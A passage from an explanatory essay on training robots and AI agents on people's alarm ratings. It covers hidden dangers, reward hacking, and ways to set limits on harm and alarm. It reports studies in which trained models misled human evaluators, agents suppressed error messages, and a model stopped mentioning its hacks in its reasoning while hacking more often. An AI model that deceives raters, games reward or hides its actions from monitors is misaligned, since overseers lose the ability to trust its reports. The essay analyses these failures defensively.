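If the arm puts the blade in a holder on half of these runs, it halves $h$ and the penalty. If it turns its gripper on half of them to hide the blade, it halves $q$. The ratings and the penalty are the same in both cases, but when the arm only hides the blade, the blade passes the wrist as often as before. If using the holder takes three seconds and turning the gripper takes none, an arm that also earns reward for speed does better by turning the gripper. A cost function that has learned to add alarm to harm has the same weakness, because the arm can lower the sum by lowering the alarm alone.

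Hiding a danger is easiest when raters can't see what makes the behaviour dangerous. A passenger can see a cyclist, but not that a sensor has failed and the car is relying on old data. A user reads a software agent's two-line summary but not the thousands of lines in its log. Raters who are short of time also miss dangers that they could have found by looking for longer.

Raters can miss a danger even when the agent doesn't hide it, if its effects appear only after they have scored the run. For example, if an agent finishes a nightly job faster by skipping the backup, nobody is alarmed until a disk fails months later. In the formula, $q$ is close to zero from the start, so the penalty hardly discourages the behaviour.

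### Selection without intent

The arm doesn't have to want to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, whatever the reason for the high score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. Let $s$ be 1 for a run with some trait, such as a hidden blade, and 0 for any other run. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies a run's probability. The trait's frequency $T$ then changes by

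$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

This covariance is positive if runs with the trait tend to gain probability.

Suppose that the arm at first carries the blade in plain view on 80% of runs, behind its gripper on 10% by chance, and in the holder on 10%. Raters object only when they see the blade. If one training step multiplies the probability of each run without a visible blade by 1.5, the hidden blade and the holder each go from 10% of runs to 15%. The covariance gives the same increase for each, $0.1 \times 1.5 - 0.1 = 0.05$. Hiding the blade can spread this way without the arm modeling what a worker can see, as long as the arm sometimes hides it by chance, because selection can't spread a behavior that never occurs.

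Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. In most versions of the experiment, each question came with a suggested answer from "another person". The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect. A random guess among the four options is right 25% of the time, so deference spread only when the suggestions were better than guesses.

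The reward in this experiment was accurate, but an unwanted trait spread anyway because it tended to accompany high scores. Soubki and colleagues compare this to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, which also developed floppy ears and curled tails within a few generations. A reassuring manner may well spread in the same way, since smooth, calm behaviour often accompanies safe behaviour.

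The equation accounts for changes from one training stage to the next, but it can't forecast a whole run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help a developer find out why a machine has become more reassuring.

### What raters can't see

An early example comes from 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that came closer to the goal, and the robot trained on a model of their choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. On a flat screen, people couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object. The researchers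 solved this by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when raters see only part of what a system does. Let $G(\tau)$ be the true value of a run $\tau$, and $o(\tau)$ the part of it that the rater sees. The rater considers which runs could have produced this view and gives each possible run $\tau'$ a probability $B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))$. Training on the rater's choices then maximises the average of

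$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, G(\tau'),$$

which is how good the run looks, instead of $G(\tau)$, which is how good it is.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software while a rater reads its log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose that skipping is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because the user will find it harder to repair. These values are invented. A rater who thinks there is a 30% chance that a silent log conceals a failure will value it at

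$$0.3 \times (-6) + 0.7 \times 0 = -1.8.$$

This is better than −5, so training teaches the agent to suppress errors even though that makes failures worse. Successful installations look the same in the log whether or not the agent suppresses errors. The agent would do better by showing its errors only if the rater were more than five-sixths sure that a log without errors meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where the same run always looks the same to the rater. If the policy that looks best isn't truly best, it must have at least one of two faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. One is deceptive inflation, where raters overestimate the policy more and it looks better as a result. The other is overjustification, where raters underestimate the policy less but it is actually worse, because it spends effort on making a good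 impression. Rewarding reassurance can therefore lead to hidden danger through deceptive inflation and to wasted caution through overjustification, as when a robot arm stops for two seconds in front of every worker to show that it can stop.

If raters know exactly how the system behaves and reason perfectly about the consequences, they can judge it correctly without watching it, so a system that looks good to them is good. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that a worker who has learned how a robot arm usually moves will be harder to falsely reassure than a visitor.

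### What raters have no time to check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes real people worse at judging a model. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

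The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and another with a reward model based on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users, who compare answers from different chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

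The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the models' outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced an output.

| Task and source of the reward | Judgements that were wrong, before training | After | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After |
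|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In the first row, people were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

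The readers used the full three minutes before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often.

The trained models' mistakes lacked many of the signs by which people recognise them. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but had fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

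These models were small by current standards, and the evaluators were judging mistakes rather than physical dangers. But the same mechanism would hide a physical danger such as a blade. The reward depended on what people tend to notice, and people noticed less after the models were trained.

### A penalty on a model's written reasoning

A more recent case involves the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. Developers read it to check for "reward hacking", which means using a shortcut to get a high score without doing the task properly. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. They gave it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

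Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, records that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

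If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept using hacking-related words about as often. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. The run was small, though, and Google didn't use it for any released model. The penalty also acted on text rather than on people's alarm, but the written reasoning served the same function as alarm because it was how an overseer would learn that something was wrong.

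### Robots that train against a learned judge

There is much less evidence on robots. *No Free Checker* (September 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, described as "largely undeveloped" the question of how far a robot can train against a learned judge before the judge's scores stop tracking performance on the task. It also reported that, across benchmarks that check safety separately from success, robots that complete more tasks aren't safer.

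A month later, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) provided some of the missing evidence in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses camera images to estimate whether a robot has done what it was told. Before training, the arm opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the upper one in 14.1%. Training raised correct openings by 10.2 percentage points and openings of the upper drawer by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the drawers instead, correct openings rose by 13.9 points and openings of the upper drawer by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error.

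The effect also appeared on a physical arm that ran the trained software, with 120 trials for each version.

| Version of the arm | Opened the correct drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would have thought that training on Robometer's scores was working. The scores also separated successes from failures fairly well overall, because in most failures the arm achieved very little, and these attempts scored low. But opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, almost as much as a success, which averaged 0.64. The average for all attempts was 0.32.

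This explains why both outcomes became more frequent. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original behaviour. If $r$ is the reward for a run and $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy multiplies each run's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When training is gentle, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace, even if it scores no better than a success.

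The same rule applies to the blade. If the starting shares are still 80% in plain view, 10% behind the gripper and 10% in the holder, and raters score these 0.1, 0.8 and 0.85 for reassurance, then training with $1/\beta = 2$ changes the shares to 48%, 25% and 27%. The arm is safer overall, since it now carries the blade past the wrist on 73% of runs instead of 90%. But it hides the blade behind the gripper two and a half times as often as before, which leaves the worker unable to see it and move away.

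Luo and colleagues used a neural network as the judge, and the robot's mistake, opening the wrong drawer, wasn't dangerous. None of the experiments by Luo, Wen or Soubki and their colleagues trained a robot or a car to avoid alarming people and then measured how dangerous it was. The claim that such training would hide physical dangers is an inference from the mechanism and from these related cases.

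### Overtrust

Hidden dangers are worse than visible ones partly because people decide when to watch a machine by how alarmed they feel. If training removes the alarm but leaves the danger, people may relax at the wrong moments and overtrust the machine, relying on it more than its reliability warrants.

The invented machine from earlier performs 10,000 manoeuvres, 100 of them hazardous, and alarms people in 80% of the hazardous ones and 10% of the rest. If training on reassurance cut these rates to 20% and 2% but left all 100 hazards in place, reports of alarm would fall from 1,070 to 218, while hazards that alarm nobody would rise from 20 to 80.

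Now suppose that an alarmed person escapes injury in 90% of hazardous manoeuvres and a calm person in 20%. Before training, the expected number of injuries is

$$80 \times 0.1 + 20 \times 0.8 = 24,$$

and afterwards it is

$$20 \times 0.1 + 80 \times 0.8 = 66.$$

The machine is no more likely to do something hazardous, but it injures almost three times as many people.

The best-known experiment on overtrust in robots comes from *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot guided people one at a time to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly. Then the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. When the participants came out, the robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the door they had come in by. All 26 followed the robot, including those it had just guided badly. In a small follow-up,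 it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

People might reasonably expect an emergency robot to know a building's exits, so following it wasn't necessarily foolish. The experiment shows how readily people can defer to a machine in an emergency, but not how training the robot to be reassuring would change this, since nobody had trained it that way.

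Research on automated cars has tested false reassurance more directly. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), 18 people crossed a road in virtual reality in front of cars with displays that showed what the car would do. For one group, the displays were sometimes wrong. Trust was very high at first and fell sharply after an error, but it recovered quickly, and people's crossing behaviour followed the same pattern.

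Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with 60 people in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*. Each participant made 50 crossing decisions in a room-sized simulator. A display on the approaching car often lit up when the car was giving way, and people trusted the car more when the display was lit. In two trials, the display lit up but the car didn't slow down. The first time, 35% of participants walked into the road. Participants reported high perceived risk in these trials, but many perceived it too late to stay on the pavement.

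In both experiments, the researchers separated the reassuring signal from the behaviour it was supposed to indicate. Training could do the same by accident. If a car were rewarded whenever pedestrians felt safe, it would learn to light the display early and often, unless something else in its training penalised false signals. Two thirds of Kaleefathullah and colleagues' participants stayed out of the road, so people don't rely on such displays blindly. But a city has far more crossings than a simulator, and a pedestrian who trusts a false signal there could be killed.

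### When reassurance comes from real caution

A designer could reply that people usually feel calm for good reasons. Passengers who find a car reassuring have often noticed that it brakes early and leaves large gaps, and both make a crash less likely. Training on their ratings would then mostly teach the car to drive more cautiously.

Some results from the same experiments support this. Luo and colleagues also trained an arm to stack a red cube on a block while another cube lay nearby as a decoy. In two of the three arrangements they tried, training on Robometer's scores eliminated stacks with the wrong cube and raised success to 84% and 88%. In the third, the share of stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. The arm chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions. Training went wrong only where the decoy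 was in that position, which gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55.

Whether training on reassurance produces real caution therefore depends on whether caution scores higher than hiding the danger. In the blade example, using the holder scores 0.85 and hiding the blade scores 0.8, so with strong enough training the arm will almost always use the holder. But if the three seconds this takes reduce the arm's score by 0.1, using the holder scores only 0.75, and strong training will make the arm hide the blade almost every time.

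Earlier braking and larger gaps often pass this test because passengers who watch the road can see them and they add little time. A backup that nobody sees fails it, because skipping the backup saves time and looks the same. Raters are also more likely to favor real caution when they have enough time to examine what happened and learn about delayed effects before scoring.

*No Free Checker* distinguishes between using a score to choose among finished candidates and using it to train new ones. If a company builds five versions of a car and only then asks passengers which feels safest, the favourite may well be one of the safer versions, because the ratings did not influence any of the designs. Training tries a huge number of small variations and keeps those that score well, so it is much more likely to find the few that reassure people without being safe.

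For this reason, even if people's alarm matches the danger well before training, it may not afterwards. If passengers who felt calm have been safe in every car so far, that is evidence only about cars that weren't trained to keep passengers calm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the same point about reward models. A reward model can predict people's judgements well for the behaviour it learned from, but fail on the different behaviour that emerges when a system is trained to score well on it.

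A designer can partly test the reply in advance. Luo and colleagues suggest running the untrained robot a few hundred times, labelling the outcomes, and checking whether the unwanted outcome scores higher than the outcomes it could replace. In all nine of their studies, this check correctly predicted whether training would make the unwanted outcome more frequent. They made seven of those predictions before training. The check needed 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single round of training.

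Before training a machine on people's alarm, engineers can label the runs that were actually dangerous and compare raters' scores for those runs with their scores for the others. If raters find runs with hazards that are hard to notice more reassuring than the average run that could occur instead, even mild training will probably make those hazards more common. This check misses dangers that engineers don't recognise and dangers that the machine hasn't yet shown.

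## Ways to set the limits

A designer who knows what raters overlook still has to decide what limits to set. Suppose that a warehouse can run its mobile robots under any of three policies, with these invented figures:

| Policy | What the robots do near people | Injuries per million hours | People alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Stop dead whenever anyone comes close | 1 | 30% |
| Gradual | Slow down from further away and steer around people | 2 | 5% |
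| Quiet | Glide past people and seldom brake | 20 | 1% |

The quiet policy causes less alarm than the abrupt one but injures 20 times as many people, so the choice between them depends on whether one looks only at alarm or only at injuries.

### Six options

The simplest option is to limit injuries and ignore alarm. Minimizing injuries selects the abrupt policy, while capping them at five per million hours selects the abrupt or the gradual policy, whichever moves more boxes. A policy that frightened 90% of people would still pass if it met the injury limit. This option also depends on a complete injury count, including people who hurt themselves jumping out of the way and injuries from hazards that the engineers haven't thought of.

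Another option is to merge harm and alarm into one cost. If $I$ is the number of injuries per million hours, $A$ the percentage of people alarmed and $w$ the weight on alarm, the best policy is the one with the lowest

$$\text{score} = I + wA.$$

With $w = 1$, the abrupt policy scores 31, the gradual one 7 and the quiet one 21, so the gradual policy has the lowest score. It scores lower than the abrupt policy when $2 + 5w < 1 + 30w$, which means $w > 0.04$. The quiet policy scores lower than the gradual one when $20 + w < 2 + 5w$, which means $w > 4.5$.

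The gradual policy is therefore best over a wide range of weights. But when a system learns its cost function from a single "unsafe" label, nobody chooses $w$. Suppose the raters put a weight of 0.5 on alarm but overlook nine tenths of the injury risk. Their labels then reflect $0.1I + 0.5A$, which ranks the policies as $I + 5A$ does, so the system adopts the quiet policy.

A designer can instead keep two separate constraints, for example at most five injuries per million hours and at most 10% of people alarmed, so that a low alarm rate can't offset too many injuries. The abrupt policy exceeds the alarm limit and the quiet policy exceeds the injury limit, which leaves only the gradual policy.

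Each limit needs its own data, and alarm is far easier to measure. If 20 out of 400 people are alarmed, the true share is probably between 3% and 8%, which is safely under the limit. If the true injury rate is five per million hours, the probability of seeing no injuries in $T$ million hours is $e^{-5T}$, which falls below 5% only when $T$ exceeds 0.6. The fleet would have to run for 600,000 hours without an injury to show that it meets the limit. Engineers therefore have to rely on force limits and stopping tests long before they have enough accident records. They are also tempted to keep adjusting the robots to satisfy the alarm limit, because those results come back within a week.

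Putting physical safety first and reducing alarm second can mean two things. One is a strict ranking, where alarm only breaks ties between policies with the same injury rate. This selects the abrupt policy, even though accepting one more injury per million hours would spare a quarter of the people from being frightened. Exact ties hardly ever happen, so a strict ranking almost ignores alarm.

The looser version accepts every policy with at most five injuries and picks the least alarming of them, which is the gradual one. Its weakness is that, within the limit, it puts reducing alarm ahead of preventing injuries. If someone proposed a policy with 4.9 injuries and 4% alarm, the warehouse would have to adopt it, and injuries would more than double while only one fewer person in a hundred would be alarmed.

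A fifth option keeps the injury limit but treats alarm as a cost to trade off against the work. Suppose that the robots move 100 boxes an hour under the abrupt policy and 92 under the gradual one, and that each percentage point of alarm counts as a loss of $p$ boxes. The gradual policy wins if

$$92 - 5p > 100 - 30p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > 0.32.$$

Unlike a merged score, the injury limit rules out the quiet policy however high $p$ is. But enough speed can still outweigh any amount of fright. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) applies a trade-off in practice, with a motion planner that combines a cost for how clearly the path conveys the robot's intent with costs for other qualities of the path.

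Finally, a designer can record when people are alarmed and use those reports only to trigger a review. The robots keep to their injury limit, and engineers look into what frightened people. If 10,000 people meet the robots, the abrupt policy produces 3,000 reports, the gradual one 500 and the quiet one 100. At ten minutes each, the abrupt policy's reports would take 500 hours to review, and in a busy warehouse most would probably go unread. The quiet policy produces the fewest reports but the most injuries, so engineers would also have to check a random sample of runs that nobody reported. This approach can be combined with any of the other options.

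### When no policy meets both limits

If the aisles are too short for robots to slow down gradually, only the abrupt and quiet policies remain, and each breaks one of the two limits. A designer who hasn't decided which limit to relax then has no basis for choosing between the two policies.

Rulebooks are a way to write that decision down. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced them for automated cars, on the assumption that a machine will sometimes have to break a rule for the sake of something more important. A rule is a function that measures how badly a behaviour violates it, with zero for no violation. In the warehouse, the rules could be

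$$r_{\text{harm}} = \max(0,\, I - 5), \qquad r_{\text{alarm}} = \max(0,\, A - 10).$$

The abrupt policy has violations of 0 for harm and 20 for alarm, and the quiet policy has 15 and 0. A rulebook also states which rules have priority over others. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines behaviour $x$ as at least as good as behaviour $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-priority rule that $x$ violates less. If harm has priority, the abrupt policy is better, because it does worse only on alarm, the lower-priority rule.

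Weighted scores correspond to giving all rules equal rank. With a weight $w$ on the alarm violation, the quiet policy would win once $20w > 15$, or $w > 0.75$. A designer can also leave two rules incomparable, so that neither has priority and they don't have equal rank. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example. This may accurately describe what people think, but the robots still have to act, so someone has to decide how to choose between the rules before the robots start work.

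The 2019 rulebooks paper suggests learning some of the less safety-critical rules and some of the priorities from data. Learning the alarm rule this way makes sense, since people are the authority on what frightens them. Learning the priority between harm and alarm from the same people would bring back the hidden-weight problem. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, sets this kind of priority by hand. It sorts its rules into groups, and every rule about avoiding collisions takes precedence over every rule about passenger comfort.

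### Emergencies

In March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the car could still have braked to reduce the impact, but this feature delayed any planned braking by one second while the system alerted the human driver. The driver braked only after the collision.

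One second matters a great deal at that point, because a car braking at 7 m/s² slows from 60 to 35 km/h in that time and loses two thirds of its kinetic energy.

Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to a preliminary report quoted in Automotive Fleet. In testimony prepared for the US Senate, NTSB (2019) concluded that turning off the Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety.

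Uber had a real problem to solve. Needless hard braking alarms passengers and can cause rear-end collisions, as it did with Cruise's and Zoox's cars. But a fixed delay applies equally to a plastic bag and a pedestrian. Suppose that the car puts the probability of a person in its path at $q$, that failing to brake for a real person would cause harm $L_{\text{hit}}$, and that a hard stop causes an average harm of $L_{\text{stop}}$ to people in and behind the car. It should brake hard if

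$$q\,L_{\text{hit}} > L_{\text{stop}}.$$

If hitting the person is 500 times as bad as the average hard stop, the car should brake whenever $q$ is above 0.2%. With a motorcycle close behind, the ratio might be only 10, which would raise the threshold to 10%. The passengers' fright hardly affects either threshold. The trade-off in this case is mostly between two physical risks, which the designer can weigh on one scale, rather than between safety and alarm.

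A limit on the average share of passengers alarmed leaves ample room for emergency stops. If an emergency stop occurs on one trip in 10,000 and terrifies everyone on board, it adds only 0.01 percentage points to that share. But a bound on braking or jerk that applies at every moment would prohibit emergency stops unless it included an explicit exception.

Hamad and colleagues make a similar distinction in their layered design for robots, where most safety functions act on request but emergency braking is always on. They leave the rules for conflicts between the other layers to future work.

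A software agent may also need to act at once in an emergency, such as by disconnecting a server when it finds an intruder copying customer records. The staff will be alarmed because they will take this for an outage, but that is a poor reason to wait. The agent still needs permission, so the company should decide in advance whether it may disconnect the server.

### Making a machine easier to read

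A designer can also change how alarmed people are, which all six options treat as fixed. The designer can soothe people with a gentle voice or a friendly face, or make the machine's behavior easier to understand.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion from predictable motion. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the robot's goal can infer it quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. If two cups stand close together, a robot hand that reaches straight for the right-hand one is predictable, but for the first half of the reach it could be going for either. A hand that swings out to the right is less predictable but more legible.

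Their model assumes that observers expect efficient movement. Let $\xi_{S\to Q}$ be the path that the hand has taken from its start $S$ to its present position $Q$, $C$ the cost of a path, such as its length, and $V_G(Q)$ the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to the goal $G$. The observer's belief that the goal is $G$ is then

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\bigl(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\bigr)}{\exp\bigl(-V_G(S)\bigr)}\,P(G),$$

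where $P(G)$ is the belief before the hand moved and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so what matters is how much closer the hand has come to each one.

Suppose that every 5 centimetres of path costs 1 and that both cups seemed equally likely at first. A direct reach has brought the hand 20 centimetres closer to the right-hand cup and 17 closer to the other. The difference of 3 centimetres gives odds of $e^{0.6}$, or a probability of 65% for the right-hand cup. A reach that curves outwards has brought the hand 17 centimetres closer to the right-hand cup but only 10 closer to the other, which gives odds of $e^{1.4}$, or 80%. The legibility of the whole path is the average belief in the true goal $G^*$,

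$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt},$$

where the weight $f(t)$ is largest at the start, when people most need the information.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, tested the model on 432 people who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a human. Some stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and got a higher score for being right sooner. They averaged 6.75 with the legible paths and 5.73 with the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The effect was small. For the two-armed robot, the path meant to be predictable wasn't the one people expected. When the researchers asked five more people how the robot would reach, each described a different movement.

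Exaggeration also has a limit. In a test of seven paths with 297 people, legibility rose as the dot swung wider, then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the widest path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. A robot that swings too wide may therefore appear to be malfunctioning.

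*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 18 people prepared tea orders beside a real robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, legible motion cut the time people took to identify the right one by 33% compared with predictable motion. Seventeen of the 18 identified the cup faster, but the whole task didn't take significantly less time, partly because some people looked back to check their guess.

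People felt about equally safe with legible and predictable motion. The questionnaire was a loose measure, since it asked whether they believed the robot liked them, and 18 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Still, the result suggests that people can understand a robot better without feeling safer. They felt less safe when a third planner made the arm twist erratically on its way to the cup, but most kept working beside it.

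What a robot should signal depends on what people need to know. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a corridor two metres wide while a robot came the other way. People learned nothing when the robot signalled its destination, because it was obviously going to the other end. They rated this robot 3.09 for discomfort on a nine-point scale, compared with 2.30 when it signalled the side on which it would pass and adapted to their path. They also moved more smoothly when it did this.

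Part of that benefit probably came from the robot getting out of the way, since it chose the side the person was less likely to take. People also didn't find it significantly easier to tell where the robot was going with any version. Better evidence for signalling comes from a version that picked a side at random and kept to it. People moved more smoothly around it than around a robot that gave no signal, though they didn't rate it as more competent. In a second study with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people move smoothly, but their ratings did not consistently improve.

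Legible motion can be unsafe. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the planner made the goal clearer by moving the path much closer to an obstacle. If the obstacle were a worker's shoulder, the clearer path would be more dangerous. A worker can also correctly infer that an arm is about to carry a blade past their wrist and still be in danger. The planner therefore has to apply the physical limit first, then choose the most legible path from those that satisfy it.

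### Testing whether a signal is honest

The same mathematics can make a robot misleading. A planner that raises an observer's belief in the robot's true goal could as easily raise belief in a false one, and *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the method to deception. A designer who uses motion, lights or sounds to reassure people needs a way to tell whether these signals inform people or only calm them.

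An honest signal makes people's beliefs about the machine more accurate, which sometimes makes them more worried. Suppose one in ten of an arm's approaches is hazardous because a blade has come loose. After each approach, people estimate the probability that it was hazardous. The error is the average squared difference between their estimate and the true value, which is 1 for a hazardous approach and 0 for a harmless one.

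| Signal | Average estimate, hazardous approaches | Average estimate, harmless approaches | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 0.130 |
| A soothing tune on every approach | 5% | 5% | 0.093 |
| A light that usually detects a loose blade | 70% | 5% | 0.011 |

For simplicity, the error is calculated as if everyone's estimate equalled the average. The light is the best signal, but the tune also produces a lower error than no signal. The tune conveys nothing about the blade, but it reduces people's overestimates of the danger on the nine out of ten approaches that are harmless. It fails because it also makes people less worried about the loose blade when they should be moving their hands away. The designer therefore has to check hazardous and harmless approaches separately.

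Accuracy and confidence can move in opposite directions, so a test needs to measure both. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), every type of signal made people's predictions of what a robot would do more accurate. Average confidence was about 4.7 without a signal, 4.2 with body motion and above 5.5 with text or sound. A designer who looked only at confidence would have discarded the body motion.

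Some researchers have tried to make robots show doubt. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), a robot arm used its movement towards a goal to express how sure it was of what it perceived. The 55 people who watched videos of the arm most often recognised the intended state, such as confidence, hesitance or fear. Hesitation passes the test for an honest signal if it occurs when the arm is unsure, even if it makes people nervous. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that robots move more predictably as their uncertainty grows, and explicitly give way or ask for clarification if motion can't resolve an ambiguity.

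An honest signal may slow a robot down. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested a robot that helps a person steer towards a goal and shows through its motion which goal it has inferred. People handed over control earlier when they could see that the robot had inferred the right goal, but the movements took longer.

### Whose alarm counts

A 10% limit doesn't specify whose alarm is averaged. Suppose 900 staff and 100 visitors meet the warehouse robots, and the gradual policy alarms 50 of them. That is 5% overall, but if all 50 are visitors, it is half the visitors. With a separate limit for each group, the warehouse would see this and could mark out a route for visitors instead of slowing every robot.

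Separate limits matter even more in public. If a delivery robot passes 500 pedestrians for every customer it serves, the customers barely affect a combined average. There is also a moral reason for separate limits, because pedestrians, unlike customers, didn't choose to use the robot and don't get a delivery from it. This supports a stricter limit on alarming pedestrians, provided that the limit doesn't take away something another person needs, as it would for the man who eats with a robot arm in a café.

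Setting the limits to suit the most fearful person would rule out almost every policy. Even the quiet policy alarms 1% of people, so if 300 people meet the robots and react independently, the probability that none of them is alarmed is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A person with a severe fear of robots may still have a strong claim to help, but a different shift or a workstation away from the aisles would help them more than slowing the whole fleet slightly.

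People who only share a space with robots also need different information from people who use them. Fraune and Knepper, in *But Where Are You Going?!*, combined five studies of people working near mobile robots in a large warehouse and found that these people paid most attention to how the robots moved, including how consistently. How a movement looks also depends on where a person stands. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier planners assumed an observer who could see everything about the robot's position, whereas a real person sees it from one side. A worker opposite a robot arm may clearly see it swing out, while to a colleague at the end of the bench it may appear to move straight ahead.

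*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes a way to plan a robot's motion for several observers at once, which can make the motion clear to some and deliberately obscure to others. This may be useful, for example to hide a delivery robot's destination from a thief. But anyone close enough for the robot to hit needs to know which way it will go, even if the designer wants to hide that from them.

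### Adapting to individuals

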